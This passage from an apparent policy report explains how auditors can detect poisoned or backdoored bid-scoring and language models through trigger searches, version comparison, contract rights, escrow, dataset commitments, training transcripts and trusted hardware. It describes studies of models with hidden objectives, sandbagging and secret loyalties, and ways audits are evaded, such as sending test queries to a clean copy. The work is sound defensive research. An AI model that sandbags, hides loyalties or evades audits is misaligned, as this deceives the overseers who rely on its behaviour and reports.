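The auditor can do much better by starting with contracts that have warning signs and that the oversight body knows are irregular. Suppose bidders fill in 25 fields, each with ten possible values. Trying every value of each field, one field at a time, on 20 such contracts takes 5,000 queries. This would find the unusual delivery code, or any other single value that reliably makes the model pass irregular contracts.

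A trigger might instead need a particular combination of values. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to vary two features together. It combined three names with four universities while keeping the candidates' credentials the same, and ran all 12 combinations through 30 scenarios and four models, 1,440 queries in all. An auditor with 25 fields can't try every combination, but can fill in every field at random, giving each value an equal chance. If each field has ten possible values, a given combination of three values appears once in 1,000 queries on average, so 3,000 queries give a 95% chance that it appears at least once. A combination of five values would take 300,000 queries.

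When one of these altered contracts passes, the auditor puts the original values back, one field at a time. If restoring a field makes the score jump back up, that field is part of the trigger. Some random combinations will make no sense, such as a bridge delivered by post, and the model may give them odd scores even if it hasn't been poisoned. The auditor should check whether the same combination also lowers the scores of other contracts.

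An auditor can find a trigger faster by starting from past bids. A contractor that has used a backdoor must have put the trigger in a real bid, which should still be in the archive. The auditor can take 2,000 winning bids and replace each of the 25 fields in turn with its most common value, which requires 50,000 queries. If the risk score rises sharply when an apparently irrelevant field changes, the auditor has found part of a trigger without having to guess the rest.

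For a language model, the auditor could delete one paragraph at a time from past proposals and look for harmless text whose removal sharply lowers the score. This test is more important for language models because the scanners that search for triggers require access to the model's weights. But it can only find triggers that somebody has already used.

### Comparing versions

The auditor should save the test inputs and outputs and repeat the tests after every update. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that query tests don't depend on how a model works inside. The auditor can therefore keep using the same tests even if the vendor changes the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

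Suppose the auditor keeps a test set of 5,000 contracts, including 40 irregular ones that have warning signs and the unusual delivery code. Last year's model flagged all 40, but this year's passes them. The update also changed the verdict on 200 other contracts. The 40 are only 0.8% of the test set but a sixth of the changed verdicts, so counting those changes by delivery code would reveal them.

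Verdicts can also change for good reasons, such as rising prices, new ministry rules, or officials' corrections to old labels. The vendor should be able to explain why the model now rates contracts with one delivery code as safer, and the auditor can check that explanation against the ministry's records. A language model may also give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should run each version several times before attributing a change to the update.

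### What award records add

Even without query access, an oversight body can look for signs of poisoning in contract awards, because a poisoned model is useful to a contractor only if it affects real contracts. According to the OECD, 16 of the 40 countries it surveyed already use data analytics to look for integrity risks in procurement. The patterns the OECD lists include unusual win rates, repeated awards to one supplier and persistently weak competition in markets that are normally competitive.

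Win rates and prices are most informative when the model scores bids. Suppose a builder won 30% of its bids before a ministry introduced a scoring model and 55% afterwards, at prices above those of similar contracts elsewhere. The auditor should check the builder's win rate with other buyers over the same period. If it rose there too, the builder may have improved. The model becomes a more likely explanation if the win rate rose only with buyers that use it, and only after a particular update.

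A risk model like the one in the running example doesn't choose winners, so its effects may appear later, in contracts that it rated safe. Suppose 5% of safe-rated contracts run more than a quarter over budget, but nine of one supplier's 30 safe-rated contracts do. Nine or more such overruns would occur by chance about once in 90,000 cases, so the result would be unusual even among 500 suppliers. This calculation assumes the overruns are independent, which they would not be if one flood caused all nine.

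Each of these patterns has innocent explanations that the auditor must exclude:

| Pattern | Innocent explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier wins unusually often | Few local suppliers, a rival's closure, lower prices, a tender that suits one firm | Its success with buyers that do not use the model |
| Winning prices are high | Dearer materials, urgent work, a remote site | Independent cost estimates and similar contracts |
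| Safe-rated contracts go wrong | Bad weather, design changes, more difficult work | Other suppliers' contracts with similar scores and conditions |

The OECD says a tender may attract only one bidder because of a limited supplier pool, restrictive tender design, geography or poor outreach to suppliers. It recommends treating red flags as a reason to investigate further.

Ordinary corruption can produce the same patterns. An official who writes a specification to suit one firm will raise that firm's win rate without touching the model. Performance records can also be false, because a contractor may collude with the officials who supervise it after the award. Good performance on paper therefore doesn't clear a supplier, and the auditor may need to inspect the finished work.

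### Why queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query tests can find faults but cannot rule them out. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and these guesses tend to miss backdoors, among other faults. Any guarantee based on a finite number of queries depends on further assumptions. The figure of 30,000 queries, for example, assumes that the trigger occurs in one tender in 10,000. If it occurs in one in a million, the auditor would need three million queries.

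Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, so a dishonest vendor could make a faulty model pass. Tests can also miss a backdoor if they don't contain its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a possible backdoor that needs two triggers at once. One of them, such as a particular company's name, would not occur in the developer's own evaluations.

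Having only query access also makes it hard to find the cause of a strange result. Casper and colleagues note that the auditor can't test the model separately from any filters the vendor has placed around it. Asking a language model to explain its score doesn't help much, because these explanations tend not to reflect how the model reached its answer.

They distinguish several kinds of access, which allow different tests:

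| Access | What the auditor receives | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Reference data, paired tests, manual searches for faults |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Searches guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Trigger reconstruction, probes, repair |
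| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the vendor's own test results | Checks on the data and methods, tracing a fault to its source |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds, because an auditor could have all the training data and still be unable to run the model. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend both it and white-box access for rigorous audits.

### What auditors found in blind tests

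Researchers have tested these arguments by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model, which learned to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. Teams with different access to the model then looked for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that methods reading the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while directly questioning the model never did under realistic conditions.

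*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, less encouraging exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

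In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, prompt the models and probe their internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger (a model that deliberately underperforms) and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they could also fine-tune the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, so more access helped with detection but did not prevent false accusations. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, and sandbagging is a different fault from favouring a bidder, so the exact scores would not carry over to procurement.

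Sheshadri and colleagues used a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Their auditor, an AI system, investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse.

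This result partly reflects how well the AI auditor used its tools, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than it seems to. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to guess correctly even with good evidence, or followed false leads. The best tool also required control over the exact format of the prompt, which a ministry's web form would not provide. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

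One of the 14 behaviours resembles favouritism towards a bidder. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The AI auditor rarely detected this through ordinary chat. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

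Lamerton and Roger studied models that secretly favoured a particular politician in certain conversations. Their five fixed query methods never detected this when the auditor did not know the beneficiary, even if the auditor knew which circumstances activated the behaviour. When the auditor knew the beneficiary, the methods succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, and in at most 3% when the poisoned examples were a smaller share of the training data. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts.

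Screening the training data worked better than querying the model. An AI monitor read 100 examples at a time and rated how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three examples with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an auditor offered either more queries or the training data should usually take the data.

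Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but warn that this quickly requires too many conversations. With 500 suppliers, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 500,000 conversations. Procurement auditors have an advantage because the possible beneficiaries are mostly on record as bidders. If the model returns a score, the auditor can also compare numbers instead of interpreting conversations. The auditor still needs to compare the results with those for other firms, because some of Lamerton and Roger's unaltered models also gave answers that looked loyal when prompted strongly enough.

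### The case for query tests

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, though they agree that it is not always sufficient. Queries test the finished model, whereas inspecting the training data cannot establish how that model behaves, because the same data can produce very different models depending on how the vendor trains them.

Query-only tests don't require the vendor to reveal its data, code or weights. An oversight body can run the same tests on several vendors' models without studying how each one works, which is a substantial advantage for an audit office that is short of AI experts. It can also test situations that have not yet arisen, and repeating the tests is far easier than asking a panel of human evaluators to reassess hundreds of bids.

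Cen and Alur say that the results of querying a model are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor queries the same model that the ministry uses and the model can't distinguish a test from real use. A vendor that hosts the model could send the auditor's queries to a clean copy. The auditor should therefore submit the tests through the ministry's ordinary account, mixed in with real contracts and in the same format.

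## Legal and contractual rights to inspect

How much an auditor can check depends on what the vendor has to hand over. This duty can come from the purchase contract or from a statute, and its source matters most when someone refuses to comply.

If the invented ministry's contract lets "the buyer" test the model at any time, the audit office still has to ask the ministry to run the tests or lend it an account, because the audit office is not the buyer. A ministry that has publicly defended its choice of vendor may be slow to agree. A statutory power avoids this problem because the audit office holds it directly, but these powers mostly cover records that already exist. Only a contract can reliably make a vendor keep last year's model, log who set each label or build a connection for automated tests.

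### The American clause on language models

The US General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the federal government use. On 28 September 2026 it issued clause 552.239-7001, which sets standard terms for buying large language models and took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may also add the clause to existing contracts.

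According to an analysis carried by Mondaq (2026), the clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It would cover an assistant like Bulgaria's ODIS if a federal agency bought one, but not the ministry's tender-risk model or Spain's BRAVA, which learn from tables. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI systems and so would have included both. GSA narrowed the scope to language models in June, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026).

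The clause also exempts language models that a contractor uses only inside its own business. It might therefore not apply when a consultancy evaluates an agency's bids with its own chatbot and delivers only a report. The contracting officer can extend the clause to such a case, and should do so if the report will influence an award.

### Testing, suspension and notice

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The freedom to choose other factors would allow paired tests for favouritism towards a bidder. The provision on ideological content is more contentious. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use such a vague term to reject vendors whose output they dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: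 Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

The March draft had more detail about testing. The government could run its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The vendor had to supply an interface for running them automatically, and the government did not have to reveal the questions. These details matter if a vendor might send test queries to a clean copy of the model, so a buyer should include them in its own order.

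Contractors may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. Government data includes anything the government submits to the model, such as an auditor's test contracts. Training on the test contracts would spoil them for later use.

An agency can suspend use of the model "at any time". Under the March and June drafts, it could suspend use until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues". The new wording suits a suspected backdoor better, because a poisoned model, like the ministry's, may have no visible performance issue.

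A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model's output worse or less truthful. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. A rule like this works only for faults that the contractor notices and is willing to report, so it would probably not have revealed the 120 false labels.

Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. An auditor could use that time to run a saved test set on the old and new versions, if the vendor makes both available. The March draft of the clause required vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to both for 30 days before a major update and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause requires vendors to use best efforts to provide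 the new model when an outside provider withdraws the old one. A buyer should specify that retraining on new labels counts as a material change, since a vendor could otherwise argue that it has not replaced the model.

Some systems work in steps, such as retrieving documents and then reasoning about them. These systems must give the government a summary of the steps they record, both on screen (if there is a user interface) and through an interface for other software, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. It might show an auditor that an assistant opened only two of a bidder's three annexes, but not why it rated the bid 4 out of 5. The March draft would have required more, including links to the sources the model had retrieved and the relevant excerpts.

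### Training data and weights under the clause

The clause does not appear to give agencies any right to a vendor's training data. Even the broader March draft required vendors only to provide existing documentation on request. This included documentation of the system's decision logic, the methods for testing its neutrality, and known biases, among them "fraudulent/corrupt interests". The last item would have been useful to an auditor, but it relied on vendors to disclose their own wrongdoing.

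In June GSA added that contractors do not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The accounts of the final clause by Legal 500, MeriTalk and Mondaq mention no duty to supply training data and describe stronger protection for products the vendor already owned. Agencies can still request documentation and test methods.

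A White House memorandum of December 2025 also requires vendors to tell agencies how they build, train and modify a language model (Ferraro, 2025, *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). This description might help an auditor identify the labelling firm, but it would not reveal false labels.

Agencies have a stronger claim to a model that a vendor has fine-tuned for them. The government owns "custom developments" made for it, while the vendor keeps the underlying model. Legal 500 counts fine-tuned weights among the custom developments that a vendor must delete when the contract ends. An agency that paid for fine-tuning can therefore argue that it owns the resulting weights and is entitled to a copy. If the vendor used LoRA, the copy might contain only the added weights, which an auditor could not run without the vendor's base model.

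The duty to delete protects confidential data, but it also destroys evidence that investigators may need if a cartel comes to light years after the contract has ended. The contracting officer can order the vendor in writing to keep the material, and should do so at the start of a contract for a procurement model. A separate rule requires contractors to preserve evidence for 90 days after a security incident, but an undetected backdoor would not trigger it.

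An auditor can inspect some base models without anyone's permission. GSA defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. An open-weight model has public weights but not public training code or data, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Anyone can search an open-weight model for triggers, and with a fully open model they can also trace a bad answer back to the training data. GSA's clause does not require agencies to buy either kind. Openness also helps less once a vendor has fine-tuned an open model on private data, because the new data is not public.

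Some of the contractor's duties extend to subcontractors, but only to those that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the model. A labelling firm that reads an agency's case files would have these duties, but the maker of the base model might not if it never handles the agency's data. During the consultation, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is sensible for protecting confidential records, but it does little to protect an agency from a base model that was poisoned before the agency bought it.

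### What American auditors can demand by law

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, can examine contractors' records. Federal statute requires most negotiated contracts above a set value to give GAO access to records that directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions relating to it. The right covers subcontractors and normally lasts for three years after the final payment. GAO can subpoena these records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But a contractor does not have to create records that it would not otherwise keep, so GAO cannot use this power to obtain a labelling log if the contractor never kept one.

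A vendor might argue that its training data does not directly pertain to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), which concerned a drug company's fixed-price contracts, the Supreme Court allowed GAO to see records of direct costs, such as manufacturing, but not of research, marketing and other general costs that the company had not allocated to those contracts. The vendor of a language model could compare its pretraining to Merck's research. The comparison is much less convincing for a dataset that a vendor assembled from an agency's archive to perform the contract. The case was about costs, so it is uncertain how a court would apply it to training data.

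Inspectors general have a broader power to subpoena documents and data they need for their work, even from parties that hold no contract. An inspector general who suspected the delivery code could demand records from a losing bidder, a labelling firm or the data broker. A company can object in court that a demand is irrelevant or unreasonably burdensome, but it usually cannot defeat the demand by claiming confidentiality.

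Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys and to bring that framework into its procurement rules. The framework must include protection against supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. This should give defence contractors security duties, but the section does not give GAO or an inspector general a new right to inspect datasets.

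### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act has rules that seem well suited to this problem, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also requires providers to manage how the data is sourced, labelled and cleaned.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their output, and mentions data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. A bidder that bribed someone at the labelling firm would probably count as an unauthorised third party. A vendor that poisoned its own model would not easily count as one, although it might well breach Article 10.

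Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk systems, remotely where appropriate. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and checks of the data and documentation have not settled the matter. Article 74 does not mention weights alongside source code, so a vendor might dispute having to supply them. A national audit office is not normally a market surveillance authority, so it would need the help of one to benefit from these powers.

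Bid evaluation is generally not high-risk under the Act. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and decisions on public benefits, but not the scoring of companies' bids. A fraud model might be on the list if the police used it to assess individuals. But Articles 10, 15 and 74 create no duties for most procurement models.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 also postponed the duties for listed uses. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The makers of general-purpose language models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training content. An auditor can learn from this summary what kinds of text were used, but that is not enough to find 250 poisoned documents.

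Buyers can fill much of the gap by contract. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published revised model clauses for buying AI. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns duties like those in the Act into contractual obligations to the buyer and covers rights to the datasets. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and a ministry may use the full version when it buys a bid-scoring model.

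Other European inspection powers do not depend on the AI Act. Competition authorities can inspect a company's premises and electronic records if they suspect a cartel. The European Court of Auditors can carry out checks on the premises of anyone who receives payments from the EU budget. Neither power is designed for examining models, but an inspection could uncover a message telling four firms which delivery code to use, which would be much better evidence of intent than anything in the model's weights.

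### The trade-secret objection

Vendors have real reasons to resist inspection. Audit offices short of AI experts may hire outsiders who also work for a vendor's competitors, and a competitor could copy a carefully prepared dataset or a set of model weights in minutes. The dataset may also contain other bidders' confidential prices. Publishing a fraud-detection model would show cartels what to avoid. Strict terms may also deter some vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an American industry group, told Will that parts of the GSA clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

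Most of these reasons are arguments against publication and are weaker against a confidential inspection. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities for their official duties. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime. A vendor also has a weak claim to secrecy over records that came from the ministry's own archive. If a secret is too valuable to show even to an inspector, some methods can verify a model without revealing its contents.

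An authority or court can also review a vendor's claim that information is secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so an audit office could not rely on it directly, but a buyer could put the same procedure in a contract.

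### The BOSCO ruling

Spain's Supreme Court dealt with a similar objection in September 2025. BOSCO is government software that checks whether electricity customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, believed the software was rejecting eligible customers and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security. Spain's transparency council gave Civio access to some technical documents but not the code, and two lower courts also ruled against it.

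The Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code. It held that intellectual property had to be weighed against the public's interest in knowing how the program made decisions about people's rights. The government's property claim was weaker because the program was its own and not a commercial product. The court also held that a general fear of attacks did not justify keeping the code secret.

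An audit office could argue from this that it should have access too, since it asks only to inspect the model privately, while Civio wanted a copy it could share. But a private vendor that sells its model to many customers has a stronger property claim than a government has over its own software. A court might also be less willing to order the disclosure of a fraud-detection model, because cartels could exploit what they learned in a way that applicants for an electricity discount could not.

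BOSCO also applies fixed rules written by people, so anyone who reads its code can see how it decides. The source code of the ministry's tender-risk model would contain only a harmless formula, because the backdoor is in the weights and the evidence of how it got there is in the training labels. A ministry that won the right to "source code" after a long legal fight could still have no access to the weights or the labels.

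### Rights to secure before signing

A buyer has the most leverage before it signs, while several vendors still want the contract. The table sets out the rights to ask for, the checks they allow, and how far the GSA clause already provides them:

| Right | Check it makes possible | In the GSA clause? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the labelled training data for every version, with contract numbers | Comparing records with the archive, counting labels by feature value, re-labelling | Apparently not |
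| A log of who set or changed each label | Tracing a false label to a person or firm | Apparently not |
| Signed hashes in a ledger outside the vendor's control, entered before training | Detecting changes to the dataset after that date | Apparently not |
| Weights, architecture and the code in daily use | Reading trees, searching for triggers, repairing the model | Arguable for fine-tuned weights only |
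| Unannounced automated tests through the ordinary account, with numerical scores | Paired tests, varying rare feature values | Automated tests, yes; the rest needs checking |
| Notice of every retraining, and a period with access to both versions | Comparing versions | Partly |
| Storage of old models and datasets for a fixed period after the contract ends | Investigating a cartel that comes to light later | Only if the contracting officer orders it |
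| The same duties for labelling firms and data suppliers | Checking labels and bought data at their source | Only for those that handle government data |

If a language model was fine-tuned on machine-written text, the contract should also give the buyer access to the model that wrote the text, to check for subliminal learning.

The contract should name the audit office as holding each right, so that the office can use these rights without the buyer's permission. It should also say that these terms override the vendor's standard licence, which may forbid customers to test or take apart the product. The GSA clause already takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms.

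Some vendors will refuse part of the list. Access to the labelled dataset would be the most important right for the ministry to keep, because the 120 contracts are easiest to find there. Access to the weights would come next, since the ministry could use them to check whether a vendor had handed over a false dataset. If a vendor refuses both, the ministry would have to rely on queries, and it can take that into account when it compares the offers.

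## Verifying a model when the vendor withholds data or design

Suppose the ministry's vendor refuses to share its dataset or weights, but says in writing that it trained the model only on the ministry's 40,000 contracts. The statement would be false if the vendor had used other records or changed the weights afterwards. It could also be true and the model still be poisoned, if 120 of the labels on those contracts were wrong. Several methods can detect a false statement about the training without full access to the model, but far fewer can detect wrong labels.

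### The vendor's own documents

The cheapest option is to ask the vendor to describe in writing how it trained the model. Many developers already publish a model card, a short document on how they built a model and what it is for. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found that these cards tended to contain general claims about training data that nobody could verify, especially about fine-tuning.

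A statement is useful if somebody could later show it to be false. "We follow best practice on data quality" is too vague to check. "The labelling firm set all 40,000 labels between March and May, and we changed none of them" is better, because an auditor can compare it with the firm's log and question whoever signed the statement. If such a statement is false, the ministry may also have grounds to end the contract or claim damages.

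Even a precise statement from the vendor can cover only what the vendor knows. If a cartel bribed one person at the labelling firm, an honest vendor would still sign, unaware of the bribe. A security certificate has a similar weakness, because it covers the vendor's procedures and the bribed labeller may have followed all of them.

### Inspection in a secure room

A vendor that fears leaks may still let an inspector examine the model under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor loads the data, code and weights onto a computer with no network connection, in a room that both sides control. The inspector brings test programs and trusted reference data, and leaves with only the counts and scores that the agreement allows. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a version in which the developer releases only hashes from the secure computers.

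If the material is genuine, the inspector can do almost everything an auditor with full access could, including counting labels by delivery code. To check that the weights are genuine, the inspector compares their hash with the hash of the model in daily use. If the vendor hosts the model, the inspector can instead run several hundred contracts through both copies and compare the scores.

The dataset is harder to authenticate, but if the model is small, the inspector can retrain it on that dataset and compare the result with the model in daily use. A model for tables can be trained on 40,000 contracts in minutes, so the inspector can do this in the room. If the vendor had brought a dataset with the 120 labels corrected, the retrained model would give a rigged contract with the unusual delivery code a risk score of at least 80%, while the model in daily use would give it 4%.

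Inspection needs no new technology, but it needs skilled people whom both sides trust. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that such third parties are rarely practical, because they need expertise in training models, strong security and access to trade secrets. These requirements are harder to meet for a large language model than for the ministry's table of contracts. An audit office whose staff already have a legal duty of confidentiality may be easier for a vendor to accept than a private firm.

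A private inspector has a conflict of interest if the vendor pays it, because an inspector that fails a client may not be hired again. Dudley (2026) reported in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, an article for the American newsroom ProPublica, that the US government relies on "independent" assessors to verify the security claims of cloud companies, and that the companies pay these assessors. Dudley's finding concerns cloud security, but a ministry would create the same conflict if it told AI vendors to supply certificates from assessors they had hired.

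The vendor can pay for the assessment without choosing the assessor. It could pay a fixed fee to the oversight body, which would appoint the assessor, receive the report directly and pay the assessor the same amount whatever the result. The oversight body could also test assessors by occasionally giving them a model it had deliberately poisoned.

### Escrow

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy of its material with an independent agent, who releases it only if an agreed event occurs. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, usually in case the supplier goes bankrupt. For a procurement model, the deposit should include the training data, the log of label changes, the training code and settings, the weights and the architecture. The vendor should make a new deposit after every retraining.

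The conditions for releasing the deposit need more thought than its storage. More useful conditions than bankruptcy would be that a court finds a contract the model had passed was rigged, that the model fails an agreed test without a satisfactory explanation, or that the vendor refuses an inspection it had promised. A clause that required proof of poisoning would be useless, because the proof is probably in the deposit.

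The deposit preserves evidence that a vendor might otherwise delete, and a vendor that knows this has a reason to be careful. But it shows nothing about the model until somebody opens it, and the files could be incomplete or false. The agent should therefore rebuild the model from each deposit and check that it gives the same scores as the live model on, say, 1,000 contracts. The vendor can then encrypt the deposit and give the key to the audit office, so that neither the agent nor the audit office can read it alone.

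Software escrow is a mature legal arrangement, and storing a table of contracts costs very little. A ministry would probably have to write its own release conditions, since the usual ones are designed for buyers who want to keep the software running rather than investigate it.

### Committing to a dataset before training

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. The signed hashes described earlier let an auditor detect changes to a file that the vendor hands over. With a commitment, the vendor can keep the file and still have to answer for individual records:

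1. The vendor adds a secret random number to each record and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single short code remains.
3. It gives this code to the auditor before training starts.
4. If the auditor later asks about one contract, the vendor reveals that record, its random number and the hashes needed to recompute the code. For 40,000 records, that means 16 other hashes.

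The random number is needed because a label has only two possible values. Without it, if the ministry's archive contained the rest of the record, anyone could hash the record with each label and see which hash matched.

The auditor can use the government's own archive, which shows the delivery code on every bid, to choose which records to open. If the auditor asked for 20 contracts for each of the 25 rare feature values in the earlier example, the vendor would reveal 500 records, or 1.25% of its dataset. The 20 contracts with the unusual delivery code would all be labelled "clean", but the case files would show that they were irregular. The vendor could not correct those labels after seeing the request, because the corrected records would no longer match the code computed from the original records.

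Commitments take seconds to compute and rely on widely used hash functions, so a ministry could require them now. Their main weakness is that a vendor can commit to one dataset and train on another.

### Training transcripts

A training transcript is a log that connects the dataset to the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) specified that it should contain the model's weights at intervals during training, the records used in each interval, signatures of those records, and the settings. A verifier picks an interval, repeats the training from the saved weights on the listed records, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved weights.

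Repeating the whole training run would be more thorough and is feasible for the ministry's small model, but it is far too expensive for large models. Choi and colleagues point out that a government verifier would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

Later research found ways to forge these transcripts. For example, a developer could start with weights already close to the finished ones, or arrange the records so that training moved towards a chosen result. Choi and colleagues make this harder by deriving the starting weights and the order of the records from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one label then changes both, so a developer that wanted to claim a different dataset would have to look for one by trial and error.

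The paper also describes a check that takes less computation than repeating the training. A model usually fits records it has just learned from better than records it has never seen. By testing 1% of the records in each training interval, a verifier can see whether the model learned from them at about the time the developer claims. On GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, this kind of test exposed training transcripts that joined two separate runs, invented some of the saved weights or left out part of the claimed data. The tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated intervals.

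Choi and colleagues say the method does not address small additions of data or small changes to the weights. It therefore cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor, which is what matters most to a procurement auditor. Repeating a training run never produces exactly the same weights, because of tiny variations in the hardware, so the verifier has to accept a near match. The effect of a few hundred extra records could be small enough to fall within that tolerance.

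The verifier also has to see the data and weights, so the method doesn't work if the vendor refuses to show them to anyone. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a public data trust check transcripts, but predicted that developers would hesitate to reveal them for commercial reasons. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an initial proposal without a proof of security. An auditor of a small model would do better to retrain it completely in a secure room.

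### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the computer's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the vendor won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions:

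1. The vendor and the auditor each check the attestation to make sure that the environment is running the program they agreed on.
2. The vendor sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the tests. Only the environment can decrypt them.
3. The environment runs the tests and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the tests to that result, and the statement goes into a public log.
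5. In daily use, the model runs in a similar environment, which stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one.

The last step ensures that the audited model is the one in daily use, not a clean copy. But if none of the tests contains the trigger, a poisoned model can pass, and the hardware attestation will correctly record that it did.

The auditor could also use the environment to examine the dataset. The vendor would load its 40,000 records, and the auditor would supply a program that counts the labels for each delivery code. The auditor would learn that none of the 120 contracts with warning signs and the unusual code was labelled "irregular", without seeing any records. The vendor would want to read the program first, since it could be written to copy out the data.

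The vendor could link that dataset to the model by training inside the environment, which would then attest that a specific program produced specific weights from a specific dataset. An ordinary processor could do this for the ministry's model.

The overhead of protecting large models has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on an ordinary processor. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens inside the protected environment and $2.61 outside it, compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for such models. Newer GPUs have built-in protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that, with well-configured software, turning on this protection slowed language models by only 1% to 3% when running and by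 10% to 13% when training on eight GPUs. Badly configured software ran 30% to 40% slower.

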